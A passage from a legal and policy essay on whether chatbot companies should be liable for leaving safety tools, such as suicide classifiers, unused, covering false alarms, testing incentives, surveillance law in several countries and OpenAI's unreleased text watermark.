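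The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's side. The replies could show that a user was writing fiction with the chatbot's help, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. A company reporting a user could reduce the risk of a mistake by including the replies, although they might also be evidence against the company.

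### Silence and unequal errors

虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Florida case, argues that users who expect to be watched may censor themselves and so hide the problems they need help with. The therapists in *Tarasoff* raised the same objection. The article offers no data, but if news of police visits led one in ten of the 1.8 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week to stop mentioning it, 180,000 people a week would no longer get even a helpline number. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reports threats against others but not threats of self-harm, which should limit this effect.

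The argument is weaker for people who threaten others, since a company may be glad to discourage them from using its chatbot to plan violence. But they can switch to a model running on their own computers, where no company can see what they write. Severe responses may therefore catch mostly people who are careless or who partly want someone to stop them.

False alarms may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose a classifier has a false alarm rate of 1% for most users but 3% for people who write in a dialect that was rare in its training data. If those people make up a tenth of users, they would receive a quarter of the false alarms. A company would not see this disparity in the overall false alarm rate of 1.2%, so it needs to test each group separately.

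Even if a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, its flags can be wrong more often for one of them. Suppose 0.3% of users in one group and 0.1% in another show signs of suicidal planning in their chats, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users in each group. About 21% of the flags would be right in the first group and 8% in the second. If the company called the police about every flag, a larger share of police visits to the second group would be needless. The company could use a higher threshold for that group, but it would then miss more people in the group who need help. The disparity would hardly matter if the company showed flagged users a helpline message instead of calling the police.

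### The human-review suit and existing surveillance

On 16 September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. Two days earlier, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies.

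The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company's own documentation, this software can miss uncommon identifiers.

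These contractors were trying to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to find people in danger, so the suit does not challenge safety scanning as such. It does show how users may react when they learn that people read their chats. A duty to review every flag would require people to read far more chats. With the suicide classifier described above, reviewers would open about 12 million conversations a week in which nobody showed signs of suicidal planning.

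The users complain partly that OpenAI misled them, so a company could reduce its legal risk by explaining clearly when people may read a conversation. In Europe it has to tell users anyway. Constantin describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if a later recipient cannot identify them. But a prominent warning that staff may read messages about suicide could discourage people from writing them. A company cannot fully avoid both the legal risk and this effect, but it can reduce the problem by having software handle most cases and telling users which few a person will see.

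Supporters of a duty to act can reply that much of the scanning already happens. OpenAI says its automated systems analyze what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models and comparisons with known illegal files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. A company that already analyzes its users' messages for its own purposes cannot easily claim that one more automated check would destroy their privacy.

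This reply has limits. Comparing an uploaded image with a list of known illegal images reveals little about a user whose image does not match, whereas a suicide classifier produces a sensitive guess about everyone it scores. Some companies also scan much less than OpenAI, and a legal duty would force them to scan more. Partly for this reason, European law bars governments from imposing general monitoring on many online services. Most importantly, the fact that a company already scans conversations does not justify the further intrusion of having a person read them or pass them to the police.

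## Would liability make developers look harder or look away?

A company has to deal with false alarms, reviewers and police referrals only once it has found out what its software can detect. If liability also depends on actual knowledge, a company that tests its chatbot takes on more legal risk as well, and can end up worse off than a rival that doesn't test. Whether this happens depends on the legal rule and on how often injured people can prove a danger the company never looked for.

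### Prodigy and Section 230

In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, wrote on its finance bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed "major criminal fraud" in a share offering. Stratton sued Prodigy for defamation.

Prodigy advertised itself as a family-oriented service. It used software to screen every post for offensive language and had "board leaders" who could delete posts. It argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court ruled that these controls made it a publisher. According to Quartz (2026), this made Prodigy liable for every message it failed to catch. Its rival CompuServe had won a similar case because the court thought CompuServe had no more editorial control than a library or a newsstand (Digital Media Law Project).

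Ain also discussed a case in which apple growers had sued local television stations for broadcasting a CBS report. The stations had the contractual right and the equipment to censor the program, and three hours to decide, but they had never censored it and were not liable. Ain agreed with that result. So a company could avoid liability by never using its ability to censor, but Prodigy became liable by using its own ability imperfectly.

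Ain expected critics to say that online services would now stop moderating. He replied that customers who wanted a family-oriented service would pay enough to cover its extra legal risk. Before this could be tested, Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overrule his decision. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. It also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

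Section 230 ended the penalty for moderating, but it protects services from liability for users' posts whether or not they moderate. Apple was immune in the iCloud case even though it had abandoned its scanning system. The law therefore removed a reason to look away without giving companies a legal reason to look. It also offers limited protection to a chatbot company, because the company's own software writes the replies.

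### A model of the decision to test

Suppose Fernway is about to release a new version of its chatbot. There is a 20% chance that, in long conversations, this version goes along with suicidal users' plans. A test that would reveal the problem costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $10 million. Fernway cannot fix the problem without first finding it. If the problem exists and Fernway doesn't fix it, the result will be $100 million of harm.

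If Fernway tests and fixes any problem it finds, its expected cost in millions is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. If it doesn't test, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Testing is better for society as a whole, but Fernway's own costs depend on the law.

| Legal rule | Cost to Fernway of testing | Cost to Fernway of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for dangers it actually knew about | 4 | 0 |
| Constructive knowledge or strict liability, with every case proved | 4 | 20 |
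| The same rules, with a fraction q of untested hazards proved | 4 | 20 × q |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, Fernway saves $4 million by staying ignorant. A rule against willful blindness would not change this, because a 20% chance is not a high probability. Under constructive knowledge, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have run the test. A reasonable company would have run it here, so staying ignorant costs Fernway $20 million.

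The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this choice in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary of his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to learn as much about risks as is best for society, because a company that pays for all the harm gains from every accident it prevents. A negligence rule may or may not have the same effect, depending largely on whether courts examine only the precautions a company took or also its decision not to investigate.

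These results change if claimants often cannot prove their cases. Testing is cheaper for Fernway only if 20 × q is more than 4, so q must exceed 20%. The general condition is:

q > test cost ÷ (chance of hazard × harm) + repair cost ÷ harm

In this example both terms are 0.1. Rarer hazards require a higher q. If the chance of the problem is 5% instead of 20%, testing still makes sense for society, since it costs 2.5 and prevents an expected harm of 5. But Fernway will test only if claimants can prove at least half of untested hazards.

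The example also assumes that a repair ends Fernway's liability. Suppose the repair prevents only 90% of the harm, leaving $10 million. The people still injured can use the test report to show that Fernway knew of the danger, so they all win, and juries triple their awards as punishment. Testing now costs Fernway 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 30) = $10 million, so q must exceed 50% for testing to be worthwhile.

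Bankruptcy and insurance can weaken the incentive further. If Fernway is worth only $15 million, it cannot lose more than that, so the expected cost of ignorance is at most 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million, which is less than the cost of testing. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic limit on what lawsuits can achieve in AI, where some possible harms are larger than any developer could pay for. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that investigating is a gamble, because a company may learn that it needs expensive precautions. A company that stays ignorant can instead pay a fixed insurance premium, which a cautious company may prefer. Insurers limit this effect by charging companies with bad records more when they renew.

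### Toxic products and the problem of proof

The law professor Wendy Wagner thinks q is very low for chemicals. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she writes that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must produce scientific evidence that the product can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research needed, but if it does none, the victim usually has no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance."

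Research also carries a matching "penalty for knowledge" because it can give claimants the evidence they lacked. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose state-of-the-art testing missed the danger, but manufacturers can't rely on this defense. Claimants can often sue in a state that doesn't recognize it, and a jury may decide that a good testing program fell slightly short. Wagner criticizes Shavell for assuming that victims have other sources of evidence and will win, which amounts to setting q to 100% in the model.

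She also separates two kinds of scientific uncertainty. "Trans-scientific" uncertainty remains no matter how much a company spends. For example, researchers cannot ethically feed people a suspected poison. "Preventable" uncertainty exists only because nobody has done the research. Both would arise in a case against Fernway. No experiment can establish whether the man who died would have accepted help, but an engineer could have found out whether the model recognized messages like his. At present the family bears the burden of both uncertainties, although Fernway could have removed the second by running a test.

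The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because a full study of one chemical took six to eight years, whereas an expert with access to the right version of a model can measure in days how well it recognizes suicidal messages. So q may be higher for chatbots, provided claimants can get that access. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a jury infer carelessness when a chatbot encourages a suicide would also raise q, because the family would not have to identify the test that Fernway skipped.

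Courts sometimes raise q themselves when a defendant's carelessness has destroyed the evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case that Wagner cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The hotel had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had warned it three times that it was breaking safety rules. Nobody knew exactly how the two had died, but the court still ruled for the family because a lifeguard might have saved them and would at least have seen what happened. When a developer leaves a classifier idle, a family can likewise lose both the chance of a rescue and a record of what happened. But the hotel had broken a specific safety rule, and there may be no such rule for chatbot companies.

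### What companies build and write down

If the law makes companies pay mainly for capabilities that claimants can prove, companies have a reason to have fewer provable capabilities. Suppose that without a classifier, claimants could prove only 5% of the cases in which Fernway's chatbot mishandled a crisis. Fernway would then pay $20 million × 0.05 = $1 million. If Fernway installed a classifier and ignored its flags, the logs might raise the provable share, q, to 90% and the cost to $18 million. If acting on the flags cost $4 million, that would be much cheaper than ignoring them but still more expensive than having no classifier.

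Ignoring a flag that the system raised is the easiest failure for a court to punish, but punishing only that failure could push companies to leave safety capabilities unused, where they help nobody. A company could also keep its classifier but delete the scores after a day, or tell engineers to discuss bad results by phone. Courts can penalize a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they have much less power if it never created the records.

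Companies do have other reasons to build detectors, such as stopping fraud, keeping advertisers and finding stolen accounts. A chatbot that encourages suicide is also bad for business, even if nobody sues. Engineers who use their company's models all day will also discover some of the models' abilities by accident. A company can probably stay ignorant most easily about narrow questions, such as how many people in danger its detector misses at a particular threshold.

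Ramakrishnan describes a criminal who uses a model with published weights for a cyberattack. The victims may be unable to show which model he used, whereas a company that hosts its own model has logs. If claimants could prove half of such cases against the developer of a hosted model but only a tenth against the developer of a downloaded one, ignorance would cost the first developer $10 million and the second $2 million, so only the first would have a financial reason to test. The difference also gives developers an incentive to publish weights, the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence in this respect, because under negligence a court can treat an unjustified decision to publish the weights as careless in itself.

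Some evidence is easier to obtain against these developers, though. Anyone can test the published model, and the version available on the day of the harm usually remains available, so a claimant doesn't need the developer's help to prove what the model could do. The link between that model and the injury is hard to prove. A suicide may be an exception, because the dead person's computer could contain both the model and the conversation.

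### Has legal exposure reduced safety research?

The clearest example comes from tobacco. In the early 1980s the Philip Morris scientists Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. Philip Morris closed their laboratory in 1984. Ten years later, DeNoble told Congress that managers had feared the research would hurt the company in lawsuits.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies from its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety. The next month, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which lawyers advised researchers to remove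 or limit findings about teenagers. Meta said no findings had been deleted. The messages are strong evidence that fear of liability affected what researchers wrote, but weaker evidence that it reduced how much they studied.

Figures on untested products are harder to interpret. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) also found that basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, but research costs money, and a company may skip it even where nobody can sue. In 1998, under pressure from campaigners and regulators, chemical companies began volunteering basic data, eventually on more than 2,000 chemicals, although liability rules had not changed. That suggests liability was only one obstacle.

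Some evidence from AI companies contradicts the theory that liability makes developers look away. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, although the figure could help future claimants show that the company knew the scale of the danger. OpenAI also uses its testing as a defense, and Ramakrishnan quotes its answer to the Raine family, which states that GPT-4o "passed that testing." A company that had done no tests could hardly tell a jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

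Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that good records could protect nuclear operators, and they think documentation requirements helped aviation by making liability more predictable. But regulators already require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to test and keep records, so these companies cannot gain much by choosing not to look. Kierans and colleagues also report that Japan's nuclear industry practiced "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster, which suggests that formal compliance is not enough.

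California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, so it may affect whether AI companies keep making them. Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer, even if they continue the research. The public would then learn less, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies were also testing less, because they can't distinguish unpublished tests from tests that were never run.

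### Safe harbors, privilege and duties to test

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A badly designed one could be worse than having none. If testing alone made Fernway immune, it would spend $2 million on testing, find the problem a fifth of the time and have no financial reason to spend $10 million fixing it. The total expected cost to society would be $22 million ($2 million for testing plus $20 million in expected harm), more than if Fernway had never looked.

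The safe harbor should therefore also require Fernway to fix what it finds, or at least to take reasonable steps. The objection is that somebody has to decide which tests and repairs are good enough. Companies cannot rely on a vague standard, but a precise one lets them design a product to pass the test. People injured by dangers the tests missed would also receive nothing. Wagner would grant immunity only to manufacturers whose comprehensive testing found the product safe, but that gives companies a reason to choose tests their products are likely to pass.

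Another proposal is a privilege for safety audits, which would stop claimants from using a company's internal evaluations as evidence. Many American states have passed such laws for environmental audits. A privilege makes it less risky for a company to record bad news, but it can also weaken the incentive to act on it. Once Fernway knows about the problem, fixing it costs $10 million and leaving it costs $100 million × q. If the privilege reduced q to 5%, Fernway would save $5 million by not fixing it. Companies could also route ordinary research through their lawyers to keep it secret. A narrower privilege could protect the evaluators' opinions but not the underlying test results or logs, and could lapse if the company failed to act within a few months. It would encourage less candor than a full privilege, since the results are often the most damaging part.

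Governments could instead make companies publish what they find, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this can reduce research. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers may suspect a silent company, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding something or never tested. A company that must publish everything loses that option, so it gains less from research and may learn less about its product, even though customers see everything it finds.

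In the model, this problem disappears under strict liability, because customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky a product is. That assumption is hard to accept when the risk is suicide, since no payment can compensate the person who dies.

A duty to test addresses the problem more directly, because a company can no longer save money by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate, but they object that regulators know too little to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A list of required tests for chatbots could be outdated within months, and a company might assume it need not investigate anything missing from the list.

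Wagner's reform would enforce a duty to test through lawsuits. If a manufacturer had not done minimal safety testing, courts would presume that its product caused an injury plausibly linked to it, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. This would bring q close to 100% for untested products, while companies that had tested would face the ordinary rules. She suggests a grace period of five to ten years and a scientific panel to define the minimum. For a chemical, that might at first be one or two short laboratory studies.

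Chatbots have no equally settled minimum for testing. A presumption based on use alone would be far too broad, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many who die by suicide will have used one for something unrelated. A fairer version would apply only if the person's conversations contained clear signs of danger and the company had never tested how its product responds to such signs. Even then, if a company ran a minimal test and got a worrying result, it might have little legal reason to investigate further. Wagner recognizes this weakness in her own proposal.

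Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer injures someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such harm, or employed independent investigators. Extra damages can make up for a low q. If claimants can prove only 10% of untested hazards, ignorance costs Fernway $2 million, and tripling the damages raises that to $6 million, enough to make testing worthwhile. But a multiplier does little for hazards that nobody can prove, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance and give outsiders the power to check their work.

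Outside evaluators may also have reasons not to look too hard. Ramakrishnan notes that many of them used to work at the companies they examine, may still own shares in them, and depend on their voluntary cooperation for access. A legal right of access would end that dependence. Addressing the other conflicts would require rules about who may serve as an evaluator, which could exclude some of the few people with the expertise to do the work.

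## How have laws imposed or ruled out such a duty, and how could one be written?

A law can require a company to act on the dangers it finds without requiring it to look for them. American law on child abuse images works this way, and European law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to look for illegal content. Recent laws on suicidal chatbot users in effect require companies to look, because a chatbot can't respond to a suicidal message that its software has not recognized.

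### Child abuse images and the Fourth Amendment

*Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires American online services to report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of them. A large service that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million for later failures. But the section does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such images. Fernway would break this law if it failed to report an image its staff had recognized, but not if it left an image scanner switched off.

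The clause about searching protects prosecutions as well as privacy. The Fourth Amendment usually requires the government and its agents to get a warrant before they search, but a private company may search its own servers for its own reasons without one. If Congress ordered the search, a court might treat the company as a government agent, and defendants could ask the court to exclude the evidence.

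The leading precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test some employees for drugs and authorized them to test others. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) recounts that even the optional tests made the railroads government agents, because the government had encouraged the testing. It made no difference that the railroads had their own business reasons to test.

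In *Ackerman*, AOL's software matched one of the four images attached to an email to a known abuse image. AOL sent the whole email to the national center, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. Judge Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that the center was a government entity or at least a government agent. Federal law gave it police powers that no private citizen has, and the government supplied up to three-quarters of its budget. The analyst had also gone further than AOL's search by opening the email and the other attachments.

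In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four of Luke Wilson's email attachments solely because its software matched them with images that its employees had previously classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google or the national center opened Wilson's files, but a police officer opened them without a warrant. Judge Berzon held that this search was unconstitutional because the officer learned more than Google had told him and looked at files no other person had viewed. The court vacated Wilson's conviction, for which he had received 11 years in prison.

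Appeals courts disagree about such cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026), the Fourth Circuit also ruled against police who accessed files without a warrant, but the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld a conviction challenged on similar grounds. The practical damage may be limited, since the San Diego task force in *Wilson* now gets a warrant before opening files that nobody at the company has viewed.

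Under these rulings, a law that made companies scan chats for threats and send every flag to the police would be on weak constitutional ground, because a classifier's guess about a conversation is much less reliable than a match with a known image. *Digital Dog Sniffers*, a student article in the Columbia Law Review, examines a milder proposal, the Cooper Davis Act, which would require companies to report suspected drug crimes and forbid them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of those crimes. The article warns that the bill would push companies into large-scale automated searches even without an explicit duty to search.

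The threat of lawsuits might have the same effect. *Internet.gov*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that a bill exposing companies to costly litigation unless they followed official recommendations on detecting abuse images would turn them into government agents. But encouragement does not always make a company a government agent. In *State v. Sharak* (2026), Wisconsin's highest court held that Google had acted privately when it scanned a user's files, partly because section 2258A did not require the scan and Google had business reasons for it.

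A search that the government requires can still be constitutional. In *Skinner*, the Court allowed the drug tests because they were meant to make railroads safe, not to prosecute employees. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it rejected a program in which a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. A law requiring chatbots to recognize suicidal users and show them a helpline number would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring companies to report those users to the police.

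### Monitoring in Europe and Britain

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, prohibits governments from imposing a general obligation on services to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. Under Article 7, companies that voluntarily look for illegal content don't lose their immunity for what users post just because they investigate it, as long as they do so diligently and in good faith. This avoids the problem Prodigy faced when a court held its moderation against it.

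Article 18 of the Act does require a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities once it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot company as a hosting service. If it did, a reviewer's finding that a user was planning a murder would trigger this duty, but a flag that no one had read probably wouldn't.

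Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, or terrorist material posted publicly. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an independent expert and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom's codes of practice also recommend that some services compare uploaded images with databases of known abuse images.

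Such an order might cover a tool like Apple's abandoned scanning system. After similar objections about encryption, British ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would not require private messages to be scanned until it was technically feasible. The power wouldn't cover Fernway's idle self-harm classifier, because a suicidal user's message is neither child abuse material nor terrorism content.

### Duties toward suicidal users

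New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, comes closer to Fernway's case. Anyone who operates an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals their chatbots made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

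Both laws apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with a user, which excludes many customer-service bots but may include general assistants. Neither law sets a maximum error rate. At a threshold of 0.95, Fernway's classifier detected only one of the four people in danger in the original example. A court in New York could ask whether that was a reasonable effort, but Fernway could show that it had a protocol.

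The laws also include little about what should happen when referrals don't work. The referral requirement is a sensible minimum, but a company could meet it with automatic messages, like the 100 or more that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, without a person looking at the conversation.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's federal government considered requiring AI companies to report suspected imminent violence, according to the Canadian news site The Logic. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) called for immediate action, noting that OpenAI had used its own internal threshold when it decided not to contact the police.

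In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), University of Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw thought new laws were possible but called reporting every suspicion "just not workable." One reason, according to CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, is that an AI company usually has only fragments of conversation, while a therapist may know about a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons. A legal duty would encourage companies to report ambiguous remarks to be safe, overloading the police.

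In Tumbler Ridge, though, the police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the firearms in her home, according to CIGI. This shows how little OpenAI could see, but also that the police could have combined the chats with other warning signs if the company had reported them.

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not impose a flat duty to report, but each chatbot company would have to submit a safety plan stating how many notifications it had made and describing its criteria for notifying the police, "if any," so a company with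 no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

The wording of the guidelines matters because suspecting a risk is a much lower standard than believing an attack is likely. A lower standard, combined with the fear of a penalty, could lead to the excessive reporting that critics predict. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will probably treat even the disclosure requirement as encouragement to hand over private chats, giving police access to conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

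The bill is stricter about the chatbot's own response. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Under Section 12, companies need not proactively search for "harmful content," but the bill defines that term to cover things like incitement to violence, not a user's own despair. So the duty to interrupt still seems to require companies to detect when a user expresses such thoughts or intentions.

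That duty has no stated accuracy requirement, and it applies equally to a passing suicidal thought and a plan. An interruption can help someone in immediate danger but may alienate a person who only wants to talk. But the bill includes a due diligence defense, which could protect a company whose good classifier missed a message or whose chatbot interrupted someone unnecessarily.

Companies would also have to summarize their research on harms in their safety plans. That requirement could discourage such research, for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell give. Accredited researchers could get access to some of the data behind the plans, but the data inventory for chatbots leaves out the conversations, so researchers might see how many flags a company received but not be able to check whether the flags were right.

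Parliament had not passed the bill by early December. The committee studying it had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). In September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

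In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of important questions to future regulations. He had recommended a narrower law that would make AI companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

### Evidence and presumptions in the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove that a product without a particular safety tool was defective, but it doesn't specify which tools companies must use. It doesn't cover versions released before 9 December 2026.

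A claimant who wants evidence from the manufacturer must first show that the claim is plausible. The court must then limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If Fernway's user had lived in Europe, his family could ask for the tool's test results and the emails about why Fernway had switched it off.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it.

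A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Fernway could, for example, produce evidence that the man had repeatedly ignored helpline numbers.

These rules help less with a latent capability, because Fernway cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran. But its ignorance is not a defense, because a manufacturer can generally escape liability only if existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If researchers had already published a simple way to test how chatbots respond to suicidal users, Fernway could not defend itself by saying it had never read about the test.

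### Safeguards for the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models focus on larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The framework must explain how the company assesses its safeguards, but the law doesn't prescribe particular ones. A company that promises to run a monitor and then leaves it off could still face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

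The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should match their safeguards to the risks, and suggested measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Developers should also do thorough elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, so that tests don't underestimate dangerous capabilities.

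No comparable rule requires developers to test whether their models can recognize a suicidal user. A developer may therefore have to spend weeks testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon, but not have to test the model's protective abilities at all. The two kinds of test use similar methods, so requiring a few tests of protective abilities would not be a great technical burden.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

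Text watermarking shows how a capability that companies use voluntarily, or not at all, can become a legal duty. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognize text from a particular model. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, described a method that leaves the quality of the text essentially unchanged.

Before the model writes each word, the system uses a secret key and the preceding few words to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate word. If the model gives a candidate the probability p, the system chooses the word with the highest value of

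r^(1/p)

Each candidate still has probability p of being chosen, but the chosen words tend to have high values of r. Anyone with the key can recalculate those values and add up a score for the text:

Score = sum of ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)) over all the words

Text written by a person averages about 1 per word. If the model always chose between two equally likely words, its text would average 1.5. A 400-word essay by a person would then score about 400, typically give or take 20, while one by the model would score about 600. A 16-word message from the model would score only about 24, and about one in 30 human messages that long would reach that score by chance. The method also works badly when the next word is almost certain, as in a famous quotation, because the system has almost no other words to choose from.

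In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermarking tool that had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. In 2023, OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier detector that did not rely on a watermark. It caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. That inaccuracy was a good reason to withdraw the detector, but OpenAI could not give the same reason for withholding the watermark.

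OpenAI gave other reasons. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that people could remove it by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. It also worried that detection could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. The Journal also reported a commercial reason, an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

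A tool that catches only careless students may still be useful to teachers, so the objection about removal is weaker than it looks. False accusations are a more serious concern. If the 99.9% figure also applied to human text, a million honest essays would produce 1,000 false alarms. The risk of losing customers to rivals is an understandable reason for one company to hold back, but also a reason for a law that binds every company. Google has shown that large-scale use is feasible. It reported in 2024 that a test on about 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality from its own text watermark.

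Lawmakers have since required some marking. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it, as far as is technically feasible given cost and the state of the art. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, postponed to the same month, requires large providers to mark images, audio and video and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, for which marking is less reliable.

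Even so, a duty to mark content is easier to write than a duty to detect danger, because developers can mark every output without revealing anything about the user's state of mind or reading private conversations.

### A candidate rule

A legislature could combine features of these laws in a rule for companies that operate large chatbots and can see their users' conversations. It would name the dangers covered, such as suicide and serious violence, so that companies didn't have to search for every problem a user might have. A company would be liable for leaving a capability unused if all of the following were true:

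1. On the relevant date, the company had the capability or would have found it through testing that the law required.
2. The capability was accurate enough, at a threshold the company could have chosen, to justify a particular response.
3. The response would probably have prevented more harm than it caused, after counting money, lost privacy and false alarms.
4. The response was no more severe than the certainty of the danger justified.
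5. The company had not recorded a good reason for leaving the capability unused before the harm occurred.

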